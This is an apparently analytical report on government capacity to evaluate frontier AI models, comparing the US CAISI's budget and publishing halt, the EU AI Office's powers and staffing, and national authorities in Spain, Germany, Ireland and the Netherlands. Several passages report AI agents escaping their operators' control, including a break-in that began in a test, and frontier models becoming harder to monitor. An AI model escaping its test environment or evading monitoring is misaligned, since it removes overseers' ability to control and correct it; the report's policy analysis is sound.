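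Involving the NSA makes sense because it knows a great deal about hacking and can compare a model's abilities with classified information about real attacks. The Treasury has a stake because banks are obvious targets for hackers. But a large security agency does not automatically have access to the newest models. IFP reports that CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether the tests are any good. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for records of the government's framework for evaluating frontier models and received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes the disclosure as "very partly" revealing the policy.

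### The halt to publication

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models (carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). They said the halt would last while the government implemented the order. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. These officials had understood the order to assign a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

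White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while the order was being completed. Removing the announcement did not necessarily end the agreements, and CAISI continued to test models internally.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser. He supported a role for the NSA but argued that published findings help researchers and companies outside government test models and find weaknesses. He also pointed out that CAISI had used its publications to show how Chinese models compared with American ones and to warn businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would still allow the government to withhold details that would help an attacker.

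CAISI has since resumed some of its publishing. Its page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, so CAISI must have completed the assessment after the reported halt. On October 16 CAISI issued guidance with the NSA and CISA on AI agents that break out of their operators' control. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, including keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. Later that month the AI company Scale published a test of chemistry risks that it had made with CAISI, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports.

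Yet AP reported on November 8 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The GLM-5.2 assessment shows that this is too sweeping, but CAISI's guidance and test questions do not provide findings about a particular model. The public still learns little from CAISI about the newest American models, which only testers with special access can examine before release.

AP also reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Being closer to the president could bring CAISI influence and money, as some think, but it could also let officials alter or suppress findings, as critics fear. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October to coordinate federal work on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces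 formation of Super Intelligence Force*, its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. None of them runs a body that specialises in testing AI models.

### More money, a new laboratory or a legal mandate

Proposals for CAISI's budget range from a modest increase to several times its present size.

| Sum | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $15 million | Operating budget, fiscal year 2026 |
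| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House |
| $26 million a year | IFP's estimate for a "limited" CAISI |
| $27 million | President's request, fiscal year 2027 |
| $84 million a year | IFP's estimate for an "equipped" CAISI |
| $100 million | Draft Great American AI Act |

IFP based its $84 million estimate on the tasks that Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan gives CAISI. Those tasks would cost $52 million: $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field, $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry, and $3.5 million for bringing in expertise. Most of the rest would pay for support staff, overheads, contractors and computing. On IFP's assumptions, $84 million would support roughly 200 people, close to AISI's size. On the $26 million budget, CAISI could run basic tests for the main dangers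 but would have little capacity for anything else.

IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. That comparison is weak, since testing a model doesn't cost more in a larger country. The task-based estimate is more useful, though it depends on how many of the tasks CAISI needs to do itself.

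CAISI's small budget is partly a matter of priorities, because the administration could increase it without a new law. NIST has about $1.1 billion for its core research, and IFP says that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of it. Moving $69 million of that money to CAISI would raise its budget from $15 million to $84 million, at the expense of other research.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that federal hiring and pay rules would still hold back an expanded CAISI. It wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a national AI laboratory as a federally funded research and development center, which the government pays for and an outside organisation runs, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Such a laboratory could pay more than the civil service and let researchers publish. A small version would have dozens of staff and cost a few tens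 of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million.

Recent centers of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up, so the proposal would do little for the next few models. It is strongest as a way to build up research over several years. The law also requires the sponsor to have enough expertise to judge the center's work, so the Commerce Department would still need CAISI.

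Transformer objects instead that no company or federal agency has to act on CAISI's findings. More money would buy better tests but wouldn't change that. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing role into law, making the centre harder for an administration to abolish. It would also order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects the bill to let CAISI do roughly what it does now, "a little bit better". The draft Great American AI Act would go further by having CAISI license independent auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one but could ignore its recommendations.

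The events of 2026 support Transformer's view more than IFP's. Burns was removed and CAISI was stopped from publishing for reasons other than a lack of money, so a budget of $84 million would not have prevented either. A law that only listed CAISI's tasks might not have done so either. It would need to protect the director from dismissal or require publication, with exceptions for dangerous details. AISI's experience suggests that a testing body can have influence without legal powers if ministers want its advice.

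### What the government gains from having the developers at home

CAISI's size is a poor measure of the US government's power over AI companies. According to Transformer, in mid-2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* describes these actions as requests that Anthropic cut off users outside the United States and that OpenAI stagger its release. Companies have more reason to comply with such requests when the government can restrict their exports.

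The federal government is also an important customer of AI companies, which lets it put pressure on them. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the administration planned to phase out government use of its products over six months. A federal judge called the Pentagon's move "Orwellian", so this pressure has legal limits. Foreign governments have less leverage, as Britain's loss of access to some unreleased models in September showed.

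None of this helps officials judge whether a model is dangerous. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities. But Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. In Mann's terms, the government had plenty of power to intervene but much less capacity to judge when it should.

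Officials also have a reason to be lenient with the companies because they are based in the United States. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, and in September the president asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". OpenAI, however, has lobbied for CAISI to keep its role and get more money, perhaps because it would rather deal with a technical body it knows than with the security agencies.

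CAISI's proximity to large security agencies has not put it ahead of AISI in published findings. According to Transformer, the reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have shared its findings privately, particularly if they came from classified tests.

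## European Commission: strong legal powers and a small technical unit

The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), has legal powers over developers, whereas AISI and CAISI can test models only with developers' permission. Since August 2, 2026, the Office has been able to demand information from developers, test their models and, in extreme cases, have a model taken off the European market. But the unit that examines the most advanced models had only about 38 staff when these powers took effect. By late November, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest power, requesting information.

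### From an information request to a recall

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Above 10^25 operations, it presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, such as large-scale harm from help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The Commission is reviewing this higher threshold. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and summarise the training data, and those whose models pose systemic risks must also assess and reduce those risks.

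In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) describes the office's enforcement powers as a sequence that starts with a request for documents and information. For example, the office might ask for a developer's reports on its own safety tests. According to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, each request must include its legal basis, its purpose, the information the office wants and a deadline.

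The AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's answers are not good enough, or after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office. It can request access through an API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model, or by other means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine, while refusing AISI risks little more than bad publicity.

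When the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to address it. It may hold a "structured dialogue" first, and if the developer offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Otherwise the Commission can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These measures would have little effect on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

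The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The maximum fine for ignoring an information request is the full 3% or €15 million, as Mondaq reports, because Article 101 of the Act lists a failure to answer among the breaches that carry the higher maximum. Christoph gives 1% or €7.5 million, but those figures come from a separate article on AI systems, the products built on models. With a maximum of 1%, a company with something serious to hide might have found it cheaper to stay silent. If a company ignored a first request, the Commission would send another and could fine the company if it ignored that one too, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande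 aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The AI Office has further powers over AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. According to Mondaq, the office's staff can enter the company's premises and interview people during an inspection.

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the office's first choice is to hold "technical compliance dialogues", meetings in which it goes through a developer's safety practices and asks for improvements, and it reserves its formal powers for cases where these fail. The office had already been holding these meetings for a year before August 2026, so the main change then was that developers had a reason to take them seriously.

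### Models that are still in testing

The Commission's powers are weakest before a model's release. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that enforcement was uncertain in the case of the Hugging Face break-in, because the break-in began in a test and the AI Act generally exempts testing before release (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official interpreted the exemption more narrowly. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects this interpretation to lead to legal disputes with the companies.

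Even if the courts accept it, the Commission could act only after a model had escaped and could not order the test that might have prevented this. Developers do have to notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the AI Office should at least know which models are coming. But AISI has tested unreleased models that the AI Office may have no right to see.

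### How many people work there

Published staff counts differ by date and by what they include. In the autumn of 2025, Transformer reported more than 125 staff for the whole AI Office. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, later told Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI Safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower figure for the unit. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) includes a breakdown by team that a Commission official provided two days after Stan's article.

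| Date | Whole office | AI Safety unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Over 125 | Not given | Transformer |
| Mid-2026 | Over 140 | Over 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 28, 2026 | Not given | 36 | Stan |
| July 30, 2026 | 145 | 38 | Soares |
| September 27, 2026 | Not given | About 40 | New York Times, in Uuk |

Soares's figures are the most useful because they are exact and dated and come from an official. The small differences between the counts for the AI Safety unit could easily come from rounding or from a few people joining and leaving. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page still gave the figure of 125 after May 2026, but that figure was probably out of date by then.

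Only about half of the office's 145 people oversee AI companies, with 38 in AI Safety and 34 in Regulation and Compliance. Most of the rest belong to four units that promote AI, for instance in robotics and health care. Virkkunen told Parliament that the majority of the AI Safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That means the unit has between 20 and 40 technical staff, compared with more than 100 at AISI. A few more may work elsewhere in the office, which recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two rounds in 2024.

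The office has also grown more slowly than planned. In autumn 2025 it intended to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought its staff to at least 160. Seven months after that deadline it had 145.

### Forty posts for 2027

On July 30, 2026, Soares reported that the Commission had proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office. The posts depended on the EU budget for 2027. AP reported the next day that the EU was expanding the office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies, which sounds as if the new staff were about to start. By coincidence, the AI Safety unit also had 38 staff, so readers could easily mistake the proposed posts for the existing staff or count the same people twice.

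The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment call from that summer, estimates about 40 openings for contract staff during 2027 to strengthen enforcement of the AI Act. These are very probably the same posts, since the number and the purpose match. The Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034.

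The posts are also not all for people who test AI. The call covers technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, without a breakdown by role. The technology specialists could be experts in anything from attacking a model's safeguards to forecasting. If half the posts went to them, the office would gain about 20 technical staff.

An engineer who wants one of these jobs has to register in the database of EPSO, the EU's staff selection office, and send a separate form to the AI Office by noon on September 8, 2026. The AI Office keeps the forms and searches them whenever a post becomes vacant. It may invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both, but it doesn't have to offer any of them a job. The wait after the deadline would be about four months for a post that opens in January 2027 and about fifteen for one that opens in December 2027, while a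 company could hire the engineer in much less time.

Several of the conditions also shrink the pool of candidates:

- Applicants must be EU citizens. This excludes British, American, Indian and Chinese researchers, even those who already live in Brussels. Xander Davies, the American who helps lead AISI's red team, could not apply.
- They need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. Most engineers from continental Europe speak good English and will meet this condition easily, but an Irish engineer who speaks only English will not.
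- They have to pass the standard EPSO test for contract staff before they can start. The test is not specific to AI, so it adds a delay without telling the office much about whether someone can evaluate a model.
- The first contract lasts one year, with extensions up to a total of six. An engineer with a permanent job would have to give it up and move to Brussels without knowing whether the new one will last. Those who stay for six years will have to leave these posts just as they have become experienced.

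Citizenship probably limits hiring most. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with European nationality is "very small", and that many of them move to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris. There is also informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any written rule requires this and attributed it to an implicit political wish. Hiring would still slow down if a unit that found three excellent German candidates felt obliged to look elsewhere.

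### Pay and the vacancies at the top

The call does not list a salary. Transformer found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, or roughly £41,000 to £90,000. The top of that range falls within the second-lowest band of AISI's 2026 red team advert. The difference in take-home pay is much smaller than the difference in advertised salaries, because EU staff pay little tax, while AISI's top salary of £145,000 leaves about £89,000 after income tax and national insurance.

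Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI. Rigid pay scales leave the Commission little room to offer more to a candidate it badly wants. AISI gets around this problem with its technical allowance.

The office hires slowly, and some candidates took other jobs while waiting for an answer, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI safety rules. At least two employees moved to AISI in 2025, while Friederike Grosse-Holz left AISI to join the AI Safety unit. The unit has still attracted other people who had options elsewhere, including Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford, and Simon Möller from Google.

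The AI Office may also have been short of money. Transformer cites a Center for Future Generations figure of €46.5 million for the office, less than half of what AISI started with. Transformer does not give the period this sum covers, so it is a poor guide to what the office can spend in a year.

Two of the most important technical posts, lead scientific adviser and head of the AI Safety unit, were vacant in autumn 2025. On July 31, 2026, two days before enforcement began, the Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Applications for the post had closed about 19 months earlier, in December 2024. The announcement did not mention a head of AI Safety, and it is unclear whether the unit has a permanent one.

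### Expertise from outside

The AI Office partly offsets its staff shortage with outside experts. It has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and the European Commission says one part of the contract covers the safety and security of AI agents. Contractors can set their own salaries and hire people from outside the EU, which avoids the two tightest constraints on the office's own recruitment. The office still needs people who can specify the work and recognise a poor evaluation. Good contractors are also hard to find. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the office's own unit.

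The Scientific Panel has 60 members, more than the whole AI Safety unit, but they are independent advisers rather than staff. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the panel held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, and its members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers. The panel has a role in enforcement because its alerts can trigger an evaluation and the office can appoint panel members to carry one out. Virkkunen convened it on October 9, 2026, to discuss the escapes of AI agents.

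The Commission's Joint Research Centre provides scientific support to policy departments. It hosts the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which mainly helps enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but also takes part in the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the AI Act. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission. In 2026, Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

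Outside experts need a secure place to test models. In September 2026 the Commission was building its own test environments so that it would not have to rely on what developers told it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. Security matters because testers may have a version of a model that few others can use. When OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model that May, journalists asked what would stop the access from falling into the wrong hands. The Commission's spokesman promised only the necessary precautions, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. At that time the Commission still depended on companies to volunteer access.

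### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first formal requests between August 24 and 26, 2026. Euractiv reported on Wednesday, August 26 that the Commission had used its new powers "this week", which began on August 24. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a spokesman confirmed that Wednesday that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq's date of Saturday, August 29 is too late, and may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes.

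The Commission sent two sets of requests. Most of the companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, because they had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. A smaller group of developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave external evaluators, what they did with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. She said some developers did not receive these questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

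The figure of 30 companies is therefore a poor measure of safety enforcement. A lawyer can check online whether a company has published a summary of its training data, but judging the company's protection against theft requires a security specialist.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. Punto Informatico called the step an investigation, but its article describes requests for information, which can come before a formal investigation.

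On Friday, November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents. Virkkunen announced this in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The office was still analysing the answers to the August requests.

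Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office. In late July, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about incidents before making them public, according to a report carried by Euronext. Yet Virkkunen said in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and lacked an overall picture. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Companies can't report information they don't have, even when the law requires them to report, and the office would need its own technical staff to notice that a report was incomplete.

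The Commission may still go further. Christoph compares the start of enforcement with that of the Digital Services Act, whose rules for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. On that timetable, the Commission could open a formal case against an AI developer around the end of 2026 or the start of 2027, and a fine could follow much later.

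The Commission also has political reasons for caution. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Most of the developers that the AI Office supervises most closely are American. In September the New York Times reported that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to step up regulation, given the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow.

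### How many people the office needs

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 staff. They had 72 in July 2026. If the office filled all 38 proposed posts and assigned every new hire to those two units, they would have 110, a little over half of his target. Pour Demain, an AI policy non-profit, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Its target covers less of the office's work than Voss's, because the compliance and safety units also deal with other parts of the AI Act.

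Virkkunen was replying to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, who had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She gave the staff numbers, mentioned ENISA's support and said that requests for information, and access to models where necessary, would become mandatory in August. Her last point is the best one, because an office that can order a company to hand over its test results does not have to repeat every test. It therefore needs fewer people than an institute that seeks the same information but relies on voluntary cooperation.

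But someone still has to check the results. In November 2026, several organisations, including Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, such as how much computing power a developer used or how its model scored in an evaluation. Mandatory access makes this legally possible, but a team of 20 to 40 technical staff could not do it for many models at once.

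The number of staff the office needs depends mainly on how many companies it tries to oversee. With 38 people, AI Safety could assign about six to each of six developers, but little more than one to each of 30 companies. Six people are enough to follow a developer's safety work closely, though probably not to run long evaluations of every new model. For this reason, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, recommends concentrating on the few developers of the most capable models.

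Meanwhile, the office's work is growing. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act made it the sole supervisor of AI systems that developers build on their own models, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Some of the new staff will have to work on these products, so the AI Safety unit may gain far fewer people than the headline number. Voss, who belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, said in autumn 2026 that enforcement was still "not on the level" he wanted. He also blamed the Commission's working methods, which he considers unsuited to such a fast-changing technology, and extra posts would not change those methods.

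## EU member states: national authorities and borrowed expertise

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but much of the AI Act concerns products that contain AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps a bank decide on loans. The member states supervise most of these products. By November 2026, only 11 of the 27 had made a final decision on which authority would do this, and most states were giving the job to bodies that already regulated something else.

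### What the states still supervise

Each state needs a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale and acts against unlawful ones. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the authority can obtain a company's documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties, and anyone can complain to it. Each state also needs a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the independent bodies that certify some high-risk products before sale.

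The Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 law that moved developers' own AI products and AI in the largest online platforms to the AI Office, still leaves the states some systems even when one company made both the system and the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, these include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI that keeps critical infrastructure safe, and AI for the courts. Some examples show how the work divides:

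| System | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model | AI Office |
| An AI assistant inside a very large online platform | AI Office |
| Recruitment software that a Spanish firm builds on OpenAI's model | National authority |
| Software that OpenAI builds on its own model to keep a power grid safe | National authority |

Suppose the Spanish firm's recruitment software ranks women below equally qualified men. The cause may lie in OpenAI's model, which the Spanish authority does not supervise. If the authority has made every appropriate effort to get the information it needs and failed, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply within 30 days whatever information the office considers relevant. If the authority suspects that OpenAI's own chatbot breaks the law, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request and should hear within four months whether the office will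 act.

National authorities therefore need enough expertise to recognise a problem and describe it convincingly, even if none of their staff could evaluate a frontier model. They must also help the AI Office with inspections on their territory.

National authorities have not yet started their most demanding work, which is enforcing the rules for high-risk AI systems. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that rules on labelling deepfakes and telling people that they are talking to a chatbot took effect on August 2, 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for those in regulated products to August 2, 2028. The delay gives states that are behind more time to hire, but it also makes hiring less urgent. New bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images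 of people without their consent, apply sooner, from December 2, 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator.

### What Article 70 requires

The European Commission's *Article 70* requires national authorities to act independently and have adequate money, people, technical resources and infrastructure. They need "a sufficient number of personnel permanently available" who between them understand AI, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety, and the relevant standards and laws. The word "permanently" seems to rule out leaving all the technical work to consultants.

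Article 70 sets no minimum number of staff, so a state could claim to comply with five people or with fifty. It requires each state to review its needs every year and to report to the Commission every two years on what money and staff its authorities have and whether these are adequate. The Commission passes these reports to the AI Board, where the member states can discuss them and make recommendations. The first reports were due on August 2, 2025, and the next are due in August 2027, four months before most of the high-risk rules apply. The reports would be the best basis for comparing the 27 states, but Article 70 does not oblige anyone to publish them.

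### Sixteen states without a final decision

States also had until August 2, 2025, to name their authorities. On November 9, 2026, six still had not named any: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia. Another ten had made decisions that still needed formal approval. The Commission confirmed these numbers to Politico, whose report Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος published in Greek as *Ευρώπη* (2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the states that have not complied.

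Earlier counts are hard to compare with this one. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight states, according to Shadow AI Watch (2026), which cites the European Parliament's research service. But the list was incomplete, since it omitted Denmark, where a law naming the authorities had been in force since August 2025. In June the Future of Life Institute counted nine states with clear arrangements, including Hungary, where a government decree had given the role to a minister. Hungary may have changed its plans since then, or the Commission may not accept the decree as a valid designation.

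Naming an authority is easy and does not show whether it can examine an AI system, but the choice of body gives some idea of its initial expertise. In about ten states, a communications regulator has the leading role or is due to get it. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency and Latvia plans to use its consumer protection centre, while Poland and Spain opted for new bodies.

### Spain: a new agency that still depends on its ministry

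Spain's government approved the statute of AESIA, its AI supervision agency, in August 2023, almost a year before the AI Act came into force. *Real Decreto 729/2023* (BOE, 2023) gives AESIA its own legal personality and assets and lets it manage its own affairs.

Its finances have been less independent. In July 2025 AESIA still had no budget approved by law, so its ministry was paying its costs (BOE, 2025). On August 25, 2026, the cabinet had to change the limits on future spending so that AESIA could sign agreements and buy services (Ministerio de Hacienda, *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto*, 2026). An agency that needs a cabinet decision before it can commit money to a contractor has little autonomy in Fukuyama's sense, regardless of its statute.

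Hiring has also been slow. In a June 2024 presentation, AESIA (2024) said it planned to recruit highly specialised AI professionals and move quickly towards a critical mass of staff. It opened a competition for permanent posts on March 25, 2025. AESIA's *Valoración provisional de la primera fase de concurso* (2026) shows that the selection panel was still issuing provisional scores for the first phase a year later. On July 1, 2026, more than 15 months after the competition opened, the agency named the people who had won 19 posts in what appears to be the same competition (*Resolución de la Dirección de la Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia*, 2026). AESIA also employs career civil servants, but its total headcount and the number of staff who can test AI are unclear.

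AESIA also borrows expertise. The Spanish foundation for science and technology has offered scientists advisory placements connected with AESIA's work, including one on disinformation (FECYT, 2025). AESIA shares supervision with other regulators. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, lists the data protection authority, the competition regulator and the electoral commission.

The 2024 presentation also included a plan to evaluate ALIA, a family of language models funded by the Spanish state. This is a sensible first exercise for a new agency because it can practise without having to persuade a foreign company to provide access, but it would not show how AESIA would cope with a developer that refused.

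### Germany: 35 posts at the network regulator

Germany gave the leading role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways. The implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), dates from July 22, 2026, almost a year after the deadline, and appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt on July 28.

The table below shows what the Bundesnetzagentur needs for its new tasks, according to parliamentary papers. The first column of figures comes from the government's bill, and the second from a budget report to the Bundestag on the changes made in committee.

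| | Government's bill | Added in committee |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 33.2 | 2 |
| Staff costs per year | €3,678,000 | €211,000 |
| Materials and other direct costs per year | €1,137,000 | €269,000 |
| Overheads per year | €1,416,000 | €82,000 |
| Extra spending, 2027 to 2030 | – | €1,000,000 a year |

The total is 35.2 posts and about €6.8 million a year, plus the extra million in each of four years. That is nearly as many posts as the 38 people in the AI Office's AI Safety unit, and the money is roughly a tenth of AISI's planned annual budget. These figures are estimates of need, and what the regulator actually gets will depend on future budgets.

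Staff costs at the Bundesnetzagentur average about €110,000 per post. AISI pays its senior engineers more than that in salary alone, so the Bundesnetzagentur will probably not attract many people who could work at a frontier AI company. It may not need them, since most of its cases will concern ordinary products. Of the 33.2 posts in the original bill, 23 are in the highest civil service grade, which normally requires a master's degree, but these could go to engineers or lawyers.

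On January 1, 2026, the regulator already had 34.18 full-time equivalents supervising companies under EU digital laws, according to a government answer to the Bundestag. That figure counts existing staff for both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, whereas the 35.2 are posts that the new law requires, so adding the two could count some people twice. The industry association Bitkom puts the additional staff across the German authorities at slightly more than 60. It thinks the authorities can manage only with lean procedures and by using AI themselves, and it worries that slow approval of certification bodies could delay companies' products.

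Much of Germany's expertise will come from other regulators. BaFin, the financial supervisor, keeps responsibility for AI in the banks it already oversees. In a statement to the Bundestag, Kilian (2026) supported this because BaFin has experience checking the AI components of banks' credit risk models, though its inspectors would have to adapt their methods. The bill also provided for a coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur to share knowledge among the authorities, according to *Position zur nationalen Durchfuehrung der KI Verordnung* (2026), a paper from the digital industry association BVDW.

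Kilian was more critical of how the bill split supervision among Germany's 16 federal states. Each state would have to find people who understand AI, and states might interpret the same rules differently. According to changes printed by the Bundestag, the parliamentary committee responded to the risk of differing interpretations by adding a federal-state committee on AI and guidance on applying the law uniformly, but neither gives the states more engineers.

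### Ireland and the Netherlands: many regulators and a coordinator

In September 2025, Ireland named 15 existing bodies to enforce the Act and announced that it was among the few states fully ready to do so, as Euronews (2025) reports. The claim was fair regarding legal designation, but Ireland had not yet set up a central office to coordinate the 15 bodies. The government planned to open the office by August 2, 2026, and published an outline of a bill to make it an independent statutory body, the AI Office of Ireland. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties welcomed the outline, particularly its promise of adequate resources, according to humanxai (2026). It is unclear whether the office opened on time, or with what staff and budget.

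The coordinator matters a lot in Ireland because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Under the amended Act, the developer of a high-risk system supervised by the AI Office reports serious incidents to the office, which passes the information to the state where the developer or its legal representative is based. Someone in Dublin will have to understand these reports and decide which of the 15 regulators should see them.

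The Dutch government published a similar plan in April 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, ten authorities, including the central bank and the financial markets regulator, would both supervise products and approve certification bodies. The data protection authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure would jointly coordinate their work.

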